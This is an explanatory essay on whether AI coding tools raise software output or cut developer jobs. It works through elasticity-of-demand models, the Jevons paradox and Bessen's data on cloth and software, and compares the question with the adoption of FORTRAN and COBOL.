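# Do AI coding gains lead to more products and revenue, or to fewer jobs?

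## Where can the gain go when software becomes faster to write?

AI coding tools use language models to write, change, test or explain software. A language model learns from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Developers began using these tools widely after 2022, and the tools have since moved from suggesting single lines to carrying out whole programming tasks. Developers are expensive, so a tool that speeds up their work should be worth a lot of money to somebody, but people disagree about who. An employer whose developers finish sooner can build more products and try to sell them, build the same products with fewer developers, cut its prices, or pay much of the gain to the company that sells the tool.

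Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the gain at different points. Code is easy to count, and a long way from revenue.

### From an idea to a sale

A hotel manager might ask a company that sells booking software for a way to let guests split a bill between two cards. Somebody at the company then has to decide whether to build it, what should happen when one card fails, and which other request will have to wait. Teams usually settle this in an issue tracker, a shared list of tasks where developers discuss what a feature needs and who will do it.

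A developer then writes the code on a branch, a separate version where her unfinished work won't disturb her colleagues. Every so often she saves a set of related changes as a commit, with a short description. The team can undo a commit if it contains a mistake. When bill-splitting works, she opens a pull request. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many developers store and share code, defines this in its help page *About pull requests* as a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another. Colleagues read the changes line by line and ask for corrections, while automated checks build the program and run its tests. Then somebody merges the new code into the main version.

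Hotels can't see the feature until the company releases it. GitHub's *About releases* describes a release as software that a team packages for a wider audience to download and use. A company that runs its software on its own servers can put each merged change live without making such a package, so counts of releases miss some of what reaches users. After the release, hotels have to notice the feature and use it. Revenue comes last and may come indirectly. A new customer might sign up because of bill-splitting, an existing one might decide not to cancel, or the company might raise its price.

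The software industry calls the path from planning through coding and testing to release the software development life cycle, or SDLC (Constantin 2026, *GitHub Universe*). Use and payment come after release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), divides the middle of this path into six levels, from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. Each level after the first combines pieces from the one before it and requires more work for review, coordination or design decisions, so a gain in writing code can shrink before it reaches release.

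### The generations of tools

Autocomplete came first. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists Deep TabNine as suggesting code in July 2019. GitHub Copilot, the first such tool to become widely used, appeared as a preview in June 2021. It suggests the next line as the developer types, and sometimes a whole function, according to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub’s AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022). GitHub put it on general sale on 21 June 2022 at $10 a month (GitHub, 2022). The developer accepts or ignores each suggestion, and the later stages of development go on as before.

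ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and developers began describing problems in a chat window and copying the answers into their code. In the spring of 2023, a few experimental projects, including AutoGPT, let a model write files and correct itself in a loop. The approach was sound, but the models were too weak for it. The best model of the time solved 1.96% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems.

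Usable coding agents arrived in early 2025. In February, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which can search a company's code, edit files, write and run tests, and commit the result. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* stresses that the developer stays involved at every step. Agents that work alone came a few months later. On 16 May, OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) presented an agent that handles many tasks in parallel on remote computers. Three days later, GitHub (2025) previewed an agent that takes an issue from the tracker as a human colleague would, works on it in the background, runs the tests, and asks a person to review its pull request.

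Tools that work alongside a developer are now harder to distinguish from tools that work alone. Codex and Claude Code can do either, and the two ways of working differ mostly in the size of the task and how closely somebody watches. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about these tools, has agents open most of his pull requests and revises each one until the feature is complete. Across GitHub, agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). These figures count pull requests and don't measure whether the software is useful. "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters," said Jay Parikh, the Microsoft executive who presented GitHub's figures.

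Agents also change what is left for people to do. With autocomplete a developer still writes the program, only faster. An agent delivers work that somebody has to check. Demirer and colleagues put this in a small formula. At a stage that agents have partly automated, useful output is

min(*a*, *φh*)

where *a* is the amount of work the agents generate, *h* is the time people spend reviewing it, and *φ* is the amount of agent work that one hour of review can clear. Suppose agents produce 50 pull requests a week, and reviewers have 20 hours and get through two an hour. Then 40 pull requests go in and ten wait. Adding agents would only lengthen the queue. Better agents would help, because cleaner code takes less time to check and so raises *φ*; if *φ* grew without limit, the stage would need no people at all. The formula is strict in one respect, since it counts unreviewed work as worthless.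 A real team can merge code that nobody has read, and perhaps pay for it later in repairs.

### Where a gain can end up

If the company does get more finished software from each developer, it can produce more software or the same amount with less labour. The extra software could be new products or better versions of existing ones, and the company could reduce labour by employing fewer people or shortening their hours.

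Whatever the company decides, the gain has to go to someone. Even if it cuts staff, it still has to do something with the wages it no longer pays. UCLA Anderson Review describes a model by the business scholars Lieberman, Garcia-Castro and Balasubramanian, based on the identity that a firm's revenue equals the sum of its payments to customers, employees, suppliers and investors. An older method, surplus accounting, tracks the gain through prices. *Generation and distribution of the total factor productivity gains in US industries* (Boussemart, Leleu and Mensah, 2016) uses this method to divide productivity growth into price changes and see which groups gained. Employees gain when their pay rises, customers when the product gets cheaper, and suppliers when they can charge the firm more. The rest is profit, some of which the state collects in tax.

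Some of the gain can go to the suppliers of the AI coding tools. At $10 a month each, Copilot for 100 developers would have cost $12,000 a year, a tiny fraction of their salaries. Agents use far more computing power. Willison reported in April 2026 that GitHub had tightened its usage limits and paused sign-ups for individual plans because long agent sessions were consuming much more than the old prices assumed. By October, GitHub was offering its largest customers a plan without a separate Copilot subscription, under which they pay for the AI credits they use. Customers on such a plan pay more as their agents do more work, so the toolmaker's share can grow along with the gain.

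Some of the time saved makes no money for anyone because developers use it to read and fix what an agent wrote. If they save five hours on writing and spend three reading and fixing, they have two hours left.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists four options open to the same company: higher wages, shorter hours, larger output with more jobs, and a smaller staff while the company keeps the surplus. These options don't rule each other out, and most companies will probably mix them, so the question is how much of the gain goes to more products and how much to job cuts.

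### An invented company with 100 developers

In this made-up example, a company employs 100 developers who cost it $200,000 each per year, or $20 million in total. AI tools make them 30% more productive, measured by finished output after review.

Each developer now does the work of 1.3. To make what it made before, the company needs 100 ÷ 1.3 = 76.9 developers, so about 77. It can do without 23 people and save $4.6 million a year before tool costs. (A 30% rise in productivity therefore allows a 23% cut in staff, a little less than one might guess.)

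The company could instead keep all 100 and make 30% more software. The wage bill would stay at $20 million, so the company would give up the $4.6 million a year it could have saved by cutting jobs. Keeping everyone is more profitable only if the extra software brings in more than that each year, after the cost of running, selling and supporting it. If the company's revenue is $50 million, the extra software has to raise revenue by at least 9.2%. A company may manage this easily if customers have offered to pay for a long list of features, but it could ship 30% more and earn nothing from it if customers already have everything they want from the product.

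There is plenty of room in between. With 88 developers the company would make about 14% more and save $2.4 million. In general, if productivity rises by a fraction *g* and the company raises its output by a fraction *q*, then

new headcount ÷ old headcount = (1 + *q*) ÷ (1 + *g*)

Headcount falls when output grows more slowly than productivity and rises when output grows faster. If our company had found buyers for 50% more software, it would need about 115 developers. Whether it could sell that much depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

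The company could keep the $4.6 million for shareholders, divide it among the remaining 77 developers at about $60,000 each, or pass it on to customers by cutting prices 9.2%, if sales stayed the same. Tools that cost $10,000 per developer per year would use up $770,000 of the saving. The saving also depends heavily on whether the 30% gain was measured before or after review. If it was measured before, and checking and repair then took up a tenth of everyone's week, the real gain would be 17% (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17). The company would then need 86 developers, and the saving would drop to $2.8 million.

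The example leaves out timing and risk, which probably matter a lot. A manager can calculate the saving from a smaller staff right away but can only forecast the revenue from new features. However, a company that lays off developers usually pays severance and loses people who know how its software works.

### What would show up in the data

Each outcome leaves a different trace, and most of the traces have some other possible cause.

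| Where the gain goes | Data that would show it | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More or better products | Releases and new apps, then downloads, use and sales | Commits and pull requests can rise while nothing new reaches users |
| Fewer workers | Headcount compared with output | Headcount also falls when sales fall |
| Lower prices | The price of the same features over time | A better product at an unchanged price is a hidden price cut |
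| Higher pay or shorter hours | Pay and hours for developers of similar experience | Average pay rises if a company stops hiring juniors |
| Higher profit | Profit margins before and after adoption | Profitable companies may adopt AI sooner |
| Payments to toolmakers | Companies' spending on AI tools; toolmakers' revenue | Toolmakers pass much of their revenue on to pay for computing |
| Review and repair | Hours spent on review, waiting pull requests, faults after release | Few companies publish any of this |

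It is hard to observe how much people use new software. For public apps, Demirer and colleagues rely on the date an app first appears in a store and its number of ratings or downloads. These data leave out software that businesses buy directly or write themselves, including the hotel software above if the company sells it by contract. A before-and-after change at one company is also weak evidence, because interest rates or the loss of a customer can change the same numbers. A convincing test needs a comparison with similar companies that adopted the tools later or not at all.

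### Hiring, separations and headcount

A company can get to 77 developers without dismissing anyone. Headcount is a stock, counted at a given moment, while hires and separations are flows, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics totals over each month. Headcount at the end of a period equals headcount at the start, plus hires, minus separations. The bureau's *Data Definitions* divides separations into quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations, which include retirements.

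If 12 of the 100 developers in the earlier example quit each year and the company replaces all of them, headcount stays at 100. If it replaces none, headcount falls to 77 in just under two years without any layoffs. The company could reach the same headcount at once by dismissing 23 people, who would lose jobs they had. If it instead leaves positions unfilled, the loss falls on applicants it would otherwise have hired, who don't appear in its personnel files. A researcher who looks only at layoffs will miss the applicants' loss. It would show up in hires and in job openings, though the agency counts an opening only when the position could start within 30 days and the employer is actively recruiting from outside.

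Layoff counts can also overstate job losses. A company that dismisses ten testers and hires fifteen engineers has ten layoffs but five more employees. The agency counts contract workers at the firm that employs them, not at the office where they work, so if our company ended its agreement with 20 contract programmers, its own headcount and separations would not change.

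## When does cheaper software mean more programmers, and when fewer?

The hypothetical company with 100 developers needed about 115 when it sold 50% more software, and about 77 when its sales stayed the same. Economists have a short formula that links how much customers buy to the number of jobs, and much of the argument about AI and programmers is about which numbers to put into it.

### If developers were the only cost

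James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, worked out the simplest case in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019). He built his model to explain jobs in cloth, steel and car making, but it works for any product.

Suppose *L* developers each make *A* units of finished software a year, so output is *A* × *L*. Each developer earns a wage *w* and the company has no other costs, so a unit costs *w* ÷ *A* to make. If competition forces companies to sell at cost, *w* ÷ *A* is also the price. A 30% rise in *A* then cuts the price by 23%, because 1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.77.

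Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, and assume it is the same at every price. If wages don't change, customers' purchases grow in proportion to *A*^*e*. Dividing purchases by what each developer makes gives the number of developers:

*L* is proportional to *A*^*e* ÷ *A* = *A*^(*e* − 1)

For a 30% gain in productivity, this works out as follows.

| Price elasticity | Software sold | Developers |
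| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no change | 23% fewer |
| 0.5 | 14% more | 12% fewer |
| 1 | 30% more | no change |
| 1.5 | 48% more | 14% more |

In this model, everything customers pay goes to developers as wages, so the number of developers can grow only if customers spend more. At an elasticity of 1, customers buy 30% more software at a 23% lower price, so they spend the same amount as before. When elasticity is above 1, a bigger productivity gain creates more jobs, so fast AI progress is not by itself a reason to expect job losses.

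The model holds wages fixed. If companies had to compete for scarce developers, pay would rise, prices would fall by less, and part of the gain would go to higher salaries instead of more jobs. *A* counts finished software, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that coding gains at 718 companies did not fully pass through to software output.

### When companies have other costs

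A software company also pays for servers, salespeople, support staff and offices. Call developers' share of the product's cost *s*, and call the fraction of any saving that companies pass on in prices *f*, for pass-through. Suppose developers make up a quarter of the cost and become 10% more productive. The product then costs about 2.5% less to make. If the price also falls by 2.5% and the elasticity is 1.5, customers buy 3.75% more. But each developer now makes 10% more, so the company needs about 6% fewer of them. For small changes, the rule is

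percentage change in developers ≈ (*f* × *s* × *e* − 1) × percentage gain in productivity

With *s* at 0.25, the elasticity has to exceed 4 for the number of developer jobs to grow, or 8 if companies keep half the saving. For a 30% productivity gain with full pass-through and an elasticity of 1.5, an exact calculation gives 16% fewer developers, compared with 14% more in the simple model. Demand for software therefore has to be elastic enough to make up for all the costs that AI coding tools don't reduce, which can require an elasticity well above the textbook threshold of 1.

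Nobody has a single figure for *s*. The invented company paid its developers $20 million out of $50 million in revenue. If it earned no profit, *s* would be 0.4 and the elasticity it needs would be 2.5. For software that businesses write for their own use, US government statisticians estimate the full cost by multiplying developers' wages by about 2.02 (Fleming, 2024, *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*), which puts wages at about half the cost. Fleming, a former chief economist of IBM, also says that software accounts for only about half the resources a corporate IT department uses. Developers' pay would then be roughly a quarter of the cost of what the department delivers, or more if the two estimates overlap.

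The rule assumes that the other costs grow in proportion to output, which is probably too pessimistic in some cases. If the hotel-booking company adds a feature for existing customers, it may need no extra salespeople and few extra servers. Most of the cost of that feature is developers' time, so a higher *s* applies.

Demand can also grow without a price cut, because products get better or somebody invents a new kind. This growth adds directly to the percentage change in developers. To keep every developer employed, customers would have to want about 6% more software at the old price in the 10% example, and 19% more in the 30% example.

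### What the Jevons paradox is about

People who expect AI to create programming jobs often cite the economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he argued that more efficient steam engines would not save coal. He wrote that, as a rule, "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption" (quoted in Schmidt, *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, 2026).

If an engine needs half as much coal for the same work, and coal is the only cost, the price of the work halves and factory owners will want more of it. If they buy one and a half times as much work, they burn a quarter less coal than before. Economists call this a partial rebound, because higher demand offsets only part of the saving. If they buy three times as much work, they burn 50% more coal than before, which is the Jevons paradox. The formula for developers also gives the amount of coal, with the engine's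 efficiency in place of *A*, so the paradox requires an elasticity above 1.

In the comparison with programming, coal stands for developers' time and the engine's work for software. A surge in new software therefore doesn't show how much developer time went into it. When productivity rises, any elasticity of demand above zero means more software, but the number of developers can still fall. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 30% gain in productivity gives customers 14% more software from 12% fewer developers.

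Popular versions of the argument often confuse the two. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap AI model in January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would soar. He may well have been right, but his prediction was about the use of AI, which could soar whether the number of programmers rose or fell. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has since extended the paradox to other professions, as Angelo (2026) reported in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*.

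A second weakness of the analogy is that software can be made without a developer's time, whereas a coal-fired engine needs coal however efficient it is. *AI and jobs*, a review of theory by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), stresses that the effect on jobs depends on how easily companies can replace workers with machines. Where this is easy, even a small improvement in the technology can shift a lot of work from people to machines, and machines also do the work created by strong demand for the product. In Bessen's model, every unit of software still requires developers, and each developer produces more units. He notes that if AI replaced developers completely, demand for software would no longer affect their jobs.

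### Ideas, and customers who build for themselves

Schmidt, who coaches chief technology officers, accepts that cheaper code means more software but still expects fewer developers. He thinks companies run out of good ideas before they run out of developers, and that AI is raising output per developer faster than demand can grow. He mentions a freelancer he knows who handles six projects at once, but one freelancer is little evidence about the market, since the clients might otherwise have hired five more people or built nothing.

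The point about ideas is more serious. A company that has already built everything it thinks worth building won't order more software because the price drops, so the elasticity in the formula is low. The usual reply is that companies have many ideas that cost too much to build. Jim Rutt, a former technology executive, argues in *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers* that cheaper development makes projects feasible that were once too small to justify a team, and lets startups try products that used to need twice the capital. Product teams do keep long lists of requested features, but requesting a feature costs the customer nothing, and nobody would buy some of those features at any price.

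In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) side with the optimists and contrast software with food. Farm machinery destroyed most farm jobs because people can eat only so much, while the amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold and a modern car contains something like 100 million lines of code. They conclude that if demand for software has a ceiling, we are nowhere near it. The contrast is a good one, but the growth of software reflects everything else that happened over those decades as well as lower prices, so it is not an estimate of the elasticity of demand.

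Schmidt also argues that restaurant owners, coaches and teachers will make their own software with AI, without hiring a programmer. He has made a newsletter tool this way, and several others that have one user. David Jayatillake develops the same idea in his essay *Jevons Inversion* (2026), arguing that anyone who is good with Excel can describe a small program to an agent and keep trying it until it works. He expects this to produce far more software, but less work for developers who build similar business applications at one company after another. Databases, compilers and security-critical systems would still need specialists, but fewer of them than there are software engineers today.

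Narayanan and Kapoor expect otherwise. They point out that FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL raised the same hope when they were new, and they think amateurs lack the judgment to decide what to build and to answer for the result. The two sides may be thinking of different programs. Jayatillake's example is a script that an office worker runs once, made in seven minutes to replace two hours of dull manual work. If no developer would have done that work before, the script adds software without creating or destroying a programming job. But when a restaurant cancels its subscription to a booking service, it takes away revenue that helped pay developers.

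### How demand for cloth ran out

Demand can be elastic for a long time and then become inelastic. Bessen explains this with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that people have many uses for stone and value each use differently. As stone gets cheaper, they first build with it in place of brick, and then pave roads with it. At any price, buyers take up the uses worth more to them than that price.

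Suppose businesses have many possible software projects, with values spread evenly from zero to $100,000. Developers are the only cost, and their productivity keeps doubling, so the price of a project keeps halving.

| Price of a project | Projects worth buying | Elasticity at that price | Developers (start = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80,000 | 20% | 4 | 100 |
| $40,000 | 60% | 0.67 | 150 |
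| $20,000 | 80% | 0.25 | 100 |
| $10,000 | 90% | 0.11 | 56 |

The first halving triples the number of projects, and employment rises by half. By the third, businesses have already done most of the projects they wanted, so the lower price brings in few new orders. Employment starts to fall once the price drops below $50,000, where the elasticity is 1, even though businesses' tastes haven't changed. Bessen proves that the elasticity also drops from above 1 to below it when the values follow a normal, lognormal or exponential distribution, so the pattern doesn't depend on the values being evenly spread.

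Cotton followed this path. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If we ignore trade and changes in working hours, that means more than three times as many workers. By the mid-twentieth century, people had about as much cloth as they could use. Bessen estimates that the elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, when a 10% price cut would have raised sales by only 0.2%. Mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused some of the loss, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. He estimates that the elasticity for steel fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15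 in 2007.

Bessen calls these figures very rough, and the model leaves out new products and close substitutes. It fits two centuries of data closely, but he fitted it after both the rise and the levelling-off had happened. An economist in 1850, with data only from the rise, could hardly have predicted when demand for cloth would level off. Economists studying software may be in the same position now.

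### Can two decades of software data settle it?

Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, argues that cheaper software still means more programmers. He calculates that US software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so employment rose. Employment reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. Output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, and Bessen finds it hard to see why a further 50% from AI should suddenly reduce employment.

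These figures show that employment can grow for two decades alongside large gains in productivity, but not that lower prices caused the growth. Over the same period, as Fleming describes, internet access became nearly universal, people began carrying smartphones, and companies moved their computing to the cloud. A bank that ordered its first phone app in 2012 did so mainly because its customers now had smartphones, and it might have ordered one even if programming had become no cheaper. The next gain in productivity may not coincide with a new device that increases demand for software.

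Price and spending data can easily give a misleading elasticity of demand. From 2007 to 2021, the official US price index for software fell by about 1.9% a year while real software spending grew 9.0% a year. If lower prices had caused all the growth, the elasticity would be about 4.5. But this calculation gives a number above 1 for any product whose price falls while people spend more dollars on it, whatever the reason they spend more. The true elasticity could be 0.5, with phones and the cloud causing the rest of the growth.

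The naive elasticity also depends on the price index, and software prices are hard to track because software changes so much from year to year. Official statistics show prices falling 2.0% a year from 2015 to 2021, while Fleming estimates 6.4%. His index raises the growth of real software spending between 2007 and 2021 from 9.0% to 13.4% a year and implies that prices fell by nearly 6% a year, which lowers the elasticity to a little over 2. The choice of index changes output and output per developer by the same proportion but doesn't affect the count of developers, so Bessen's productivity figures are less certain than his conclusion that employment grew.

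Part of the official measure is also circular. Companies don't sell the software they write for themselves, so statisticians estimate spending on it largely from the number of developers and their wages. A pay rise for these developers therefore counts as more spending. How much of that increase counts as extra output depends on the price index, which itself relies on assumptions about productivity.

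Price data since 2022 don't fit the argument from lower prices well. Software prices in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* fell by 30% between 2003 and 2022, but by only 1.2% in the next three years, just as Bessen's measure of productivity began to grow faster. The prices charged by software publishers rose by almost 12% between 2022 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Information*. Most other prices were rising too, so software may still have become cheaper relative to other things, and the indexes may be missing improvements in quality. The data are also noisy over short periods. The quarterly figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Private Domestic Investment* went from falling at an annual rate of 12.0% in the second quarter of 2025 to rising at 7.1% in the third.

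Output has kept growing. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index* rose by nearly 14% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But developer employment can reach a record high and still be lower than it would have been without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that it has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it would have otherwise.

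To isolate the effect of price on demand for software, a researcher would need to compare similar markets where software became cheaper at different times for reasons unrelated to demand, which national totals don't allow.

### One company's customers and the whole market's

A company that cuts its price sells more to its existing customers and also takes customers from its rivals. It can't take customers this way if every company cuts its price, so demand is usually more elastic for one company than for the whole market. Managers who see their own sales jump after a price cut can easily overestimate how much more software customers would buy if all prices fell.

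Imagine ten equal companies that sell hotel-booking software, with 100 developers each and no other costs. One of them adopts AI tools, becomes 30% more productive, cuts its price and sells 60% more, taking all the extra sales from its rivals. It now needs 123 developers. The other nine lose about 7% of their sales each and cut back to 93, so the ten companies together go from 1,000 developers to about 963. A researcher who compared the adopter with its rivals would find that it had about a third more developers, and might conclude that AI creates jobs.

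Then the other nine adopt the same tools and cut their prices too, and the first company loses its advantage. If the elasticity for the whole market is 0.5, hotels buy 14% more booking software than they did at the start, and each of the ten companies ends up with about 88 developers.

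## What happened after compilers and high-level languages?

Programming has become much cheaper before. In the 1950s, compilers took over most of the work programmers then did, yet the number of programmers grew for decades afterwards. People who expect AI to create programming jobs often cite this history. The publisher Tim O'Reilly attributes the growth to elastic demand but gives no counts. But IBM recorded the savings it expected from FORTRAN, and a few early users measured their actual savings.

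### One line of FORTRAN

A processor carries out only very simple instructions, such as copying a number out of memory or adding two numbers. Each type of computer has its own set of instructions, called its machine language. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), John Backus, who led the FORTRAN team at IBM, recalls that before 1954 almost all programmers wrote in machine language or assembly language. Assembly language gives the instructions short names, but programmers still write roughly one line for each instruction.

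FORTRAN is a high-level language, which lets people write something close to ordinary algebra. An engineer who wanted to work out a hotel bill could write

TOTAL = RATE * STAY + TAX

where the asterisk means "multiply". On the IBM 704, the large scientific computer for which the team designed FORTRAN, the same calculation takes four lines of assembly language.

| Instruction | What the computer does |
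| --- | --- |
| LDQ RATE | Copies the room rate from memory into the processor |
| FMP STAY | Multiplies it by the length of the stay |
| FAD TAX | Adds the tax |
| STO TOTAL | Stores the result in memory |

A FORTRAN compiler is a program that translates lines of FORTRAN into machine instructions. In its primer for beginners, IBM (1957) warned that the machine "has no ability to understand what was meant", so a single missing decimal point could spoil a statement. The compiler could still avoid repeating some calculations. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) gives a formula for the root of a quadratic equation in which B/2 appears twice, and the compiled program calculates it only once.

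There were compilers before FORTRAN's. Grace Hopper's group at Remington Rand was using its A-2 compiler by 1953, but A-2 mostly put programs together from ready-made pieces of code in a library, and its users still wrote rows of cryptic codes. At MIT, Laning and Zierler had a compiler that accepted algebra by 1953, but it made programs run about ten times slower.

### What IBM promised and what users measured

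Backus proposed FORTRAN to his boss in late 1953, mainly because programmers had become expensive. A computer centre usually spent at least as much on them as on the computer, and between a quarter and a half of the computer's time went to debugging.

In its first description of FORTRAN, IBM (1954) broke down each dollar that a customer spent on solving an average problem. Analysing the problem and planning the program took a little under 25 cents, and paying people to code and debug it took a little over 25 cents. Machine time for debugging took about 25 cents, and machine time for computing the answer took the rest. IBM claimed that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and so cut the cost of a problem by more than half. Even this extravagant promise would have left about half the cost, which went to analysis, planning and computing the answer.

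Backus later called his team "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging. The FORTRAN compiler was also late. For more than two years the team expected to finish in about six months, and it shipped the compiler in April 1957. The first version had weak error messages. Ryckman, who supervised computer operations at General Motors' research laboratories when FORTRAN arrived, says in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that newcomers there who left out a parenthesis got an error message about a "nonzero level reduction".

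Even so, the savings were large. In *Automatic Programming*, Backus (1958) cites the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of many jobs in both FORTRAN and assembly language. General Motors made its own measurements.

| Quantity | Source | Assembly language compared with FORTRAN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines to write | Backus | 7 to 1 |
| Effort of programming and coding, without analysis | Ryckman | between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 |
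| Cost per debugged instruction | Backus | about 4 to 1 |
| Whole cost of a typical programming job, including computer time | Ryckman | 2.5 to 1 |

The reduction in total cost was smaller than the gain in lines of code, much like the drop-off Demirer and colleagues describe for AI. By the contract firm's figures, programming and debugging made up between half and three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem in assembly language, so cutting them by 75% would have reduced the total by 38% to 56%.

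A more spectacular example is better remembered than these averages. Backus and colleagues described a programmer who, after a one-day course, spent four hours writing a 47-statement program that compiled to about 1,000 machine instructions. He guessed that coding it by hand might have taken three days. Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, presents a reduction from 1,000 instructions to about 50 statements as what FORTRAN could do. But that is about three times the average ratio, and Backus and colleagues themselves warned that examples chosen by a system's makers are seldom a good measure of it.

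General Motors used much of its gain from FORTRAN to write more software. Within eight months, FORTRAN accounted for 40% of the 704's workload. Ryckman estimated that the workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if the laboratory had stayed with assembly language. He also said the measured savings soon lost much of their meaning because people began writing larger and more complex programs.

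Other companies adopted FORTRAN nearly as fast. In April 1958, a year after its release, a survey of 26 sites with a 704 found that more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. By that autumn, it produced over half of the instructions for some 66 of these machines.

### The "priesthood"

Most of the customers who heard Backus describe FORTRAN in 1954 and 1955 didn't believe him, with some reason. Enthusiasts had advertised earlier systems as having almost human powers of understanding, but those systems were clumsy and full of exceptions, and they slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten.

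The speed of compiled programs mattered because computer time was expensive. In IBM's own breakdown of a dollar, the final run cost 25 cents. If compiled programs had run at half the speed of hand-written ones, it would have cost 50 cents, and about half of the promised saving would have disappeared. For a program that a company ran every night, the loss could easily have exceeded the saving. Backus thought FORTRAN would be in serious danger of rejection if its programs were only half as fast, so his team put most of its work into making them efficient. By 1958 users were finding that compiled programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones.

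Pride was also a factor. Backus (1976), in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, writes that many programmers saw themselves as a "priesthood" with skills far too complex for ordinary people. They welcomed tools that spared them clerical drudgery but ridiculed plans to let more people program. Backus's own plans were among those ridiculed, but others remembered the resistance too. JAN Lee, who chaired the 1978 conference session where Backus gave the talk recorded in *Transcript of Presentation*, admitted that he had been one of those "steadfastly resisting" algebraic languages.

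Backus hardly mentions fear for jobs in his writing about the resistance to automatic programming. Haldar does mention this fear, saying that Hopper's managers and colleagues thought automatic programming was crazy and feared it would make programmers obsolete.

### New people at the keyboard

Backus's team wanted engineers and scientists to be able to write their own programs, and IBM's primer was written for readers who knew nothing about computing. General Motors had 15 to 20 full-time programmers, who couldn't keep up with demand. Ryckman's laboratory expected FORTRAN to make these programmers faster, but expected training other groups of staff to program to matter more. By the end of 1957, work from these groups made up more of the FORTRAN workload than the old assembly programs the laboratory had converted.

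A count of programmers would not include engineers who learned FORTRAN, so it is hard to say how much programming grew in total. These engineers were amateurs building their own software, and those in the laboratories did rather well at it. Jayatillake's argument with Narayanan and Kapoor about such amateurs is therefore at least as old as FORTRAN.

COBOL was the equivalent for business. According to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), an essay by a computer science teacher, the committee that designed it in 1959 and 1960 agreed unanimously "that more people should be able to program". The committee wanted the language to use as much English as possible and to suit inexperienced programmers, even if this made it less powerful. For example, a COBOL programmer writes MOVE amount TO total. Some people hoped managers would read such programs and perhaps write them.

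Managers mostly didn't write COBOL programs themselves. According to Haldar, companies instead trained people without a technical background to be useful COBOL programmers in a few months. He cites a 1965 briefing for managers in which the computer maker Honeywell conceded that a highly skilled assembly programmer could still write more efficient code than COBOL produced, but asked how many such people an ordinary company could find, or needed. FORTRAN let scientists program without changing their profession, while COBOL seems to have brought new people into the programming profession. Either group could in principle have taken work away from existing programmers, but there was apparently enough work for everyone.

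### The backlog and the tools meant to end it

By the 1970s, company programmers had fallen far behind on requests for software, a problem people in the industry called the application backlog. In *98% of Developers can’t program a computer*, Berenson (2026) recalls that business staff who asked for a new report were told no one could start on it for a year. Berenson, an engineer who worked on databases and programming tools at Digital Equipment Corporation and Microsoft, is writing from memory, without survey data.

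A backlog protects jobs, but perhaps not for long. Suppose a department has 20 programmers who finish 100 reports a year, while another 100 reports are waiting and business staff ask for 100 new ones each year. A new tool then doubles the programmers' output. They clear the backlog in one year, and after that ten of them can handle the new requests. All 20 keep their jobs only if requests double too. That could well happen, since people who face a year's wait stop asking for small things, and the length of the backlog is a poor guide to how many requests they would make if the wait were shorter.

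Software companies responded to the backlog with fourth-generation languages, in which a user describes the report or data she wants and the software works out the steps. (Machine language was the first generation, assembly language the second, and FORTRAN and COBOL part of the third.) Early examples such as RAMIS, FOCUS and Datatrieve were supposed to make programmers faster and let other staff do without programmers.

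The promises soon went further. In 1981 James Martin published the book *Application Development Without Programmers*. That year a small British company released The Last One, a program that let users choose options from menus and then wrote the code for them. It got its name because its creator thought people would never need to write another program. In 1987 the Israeli newspaper Maariv ran the headline "programming, a profession with no future". A specialist quoted in the article said the new tools needed much less professional knowledge and halved project times, and cited American studies showing that fewer students were choosing computer science.

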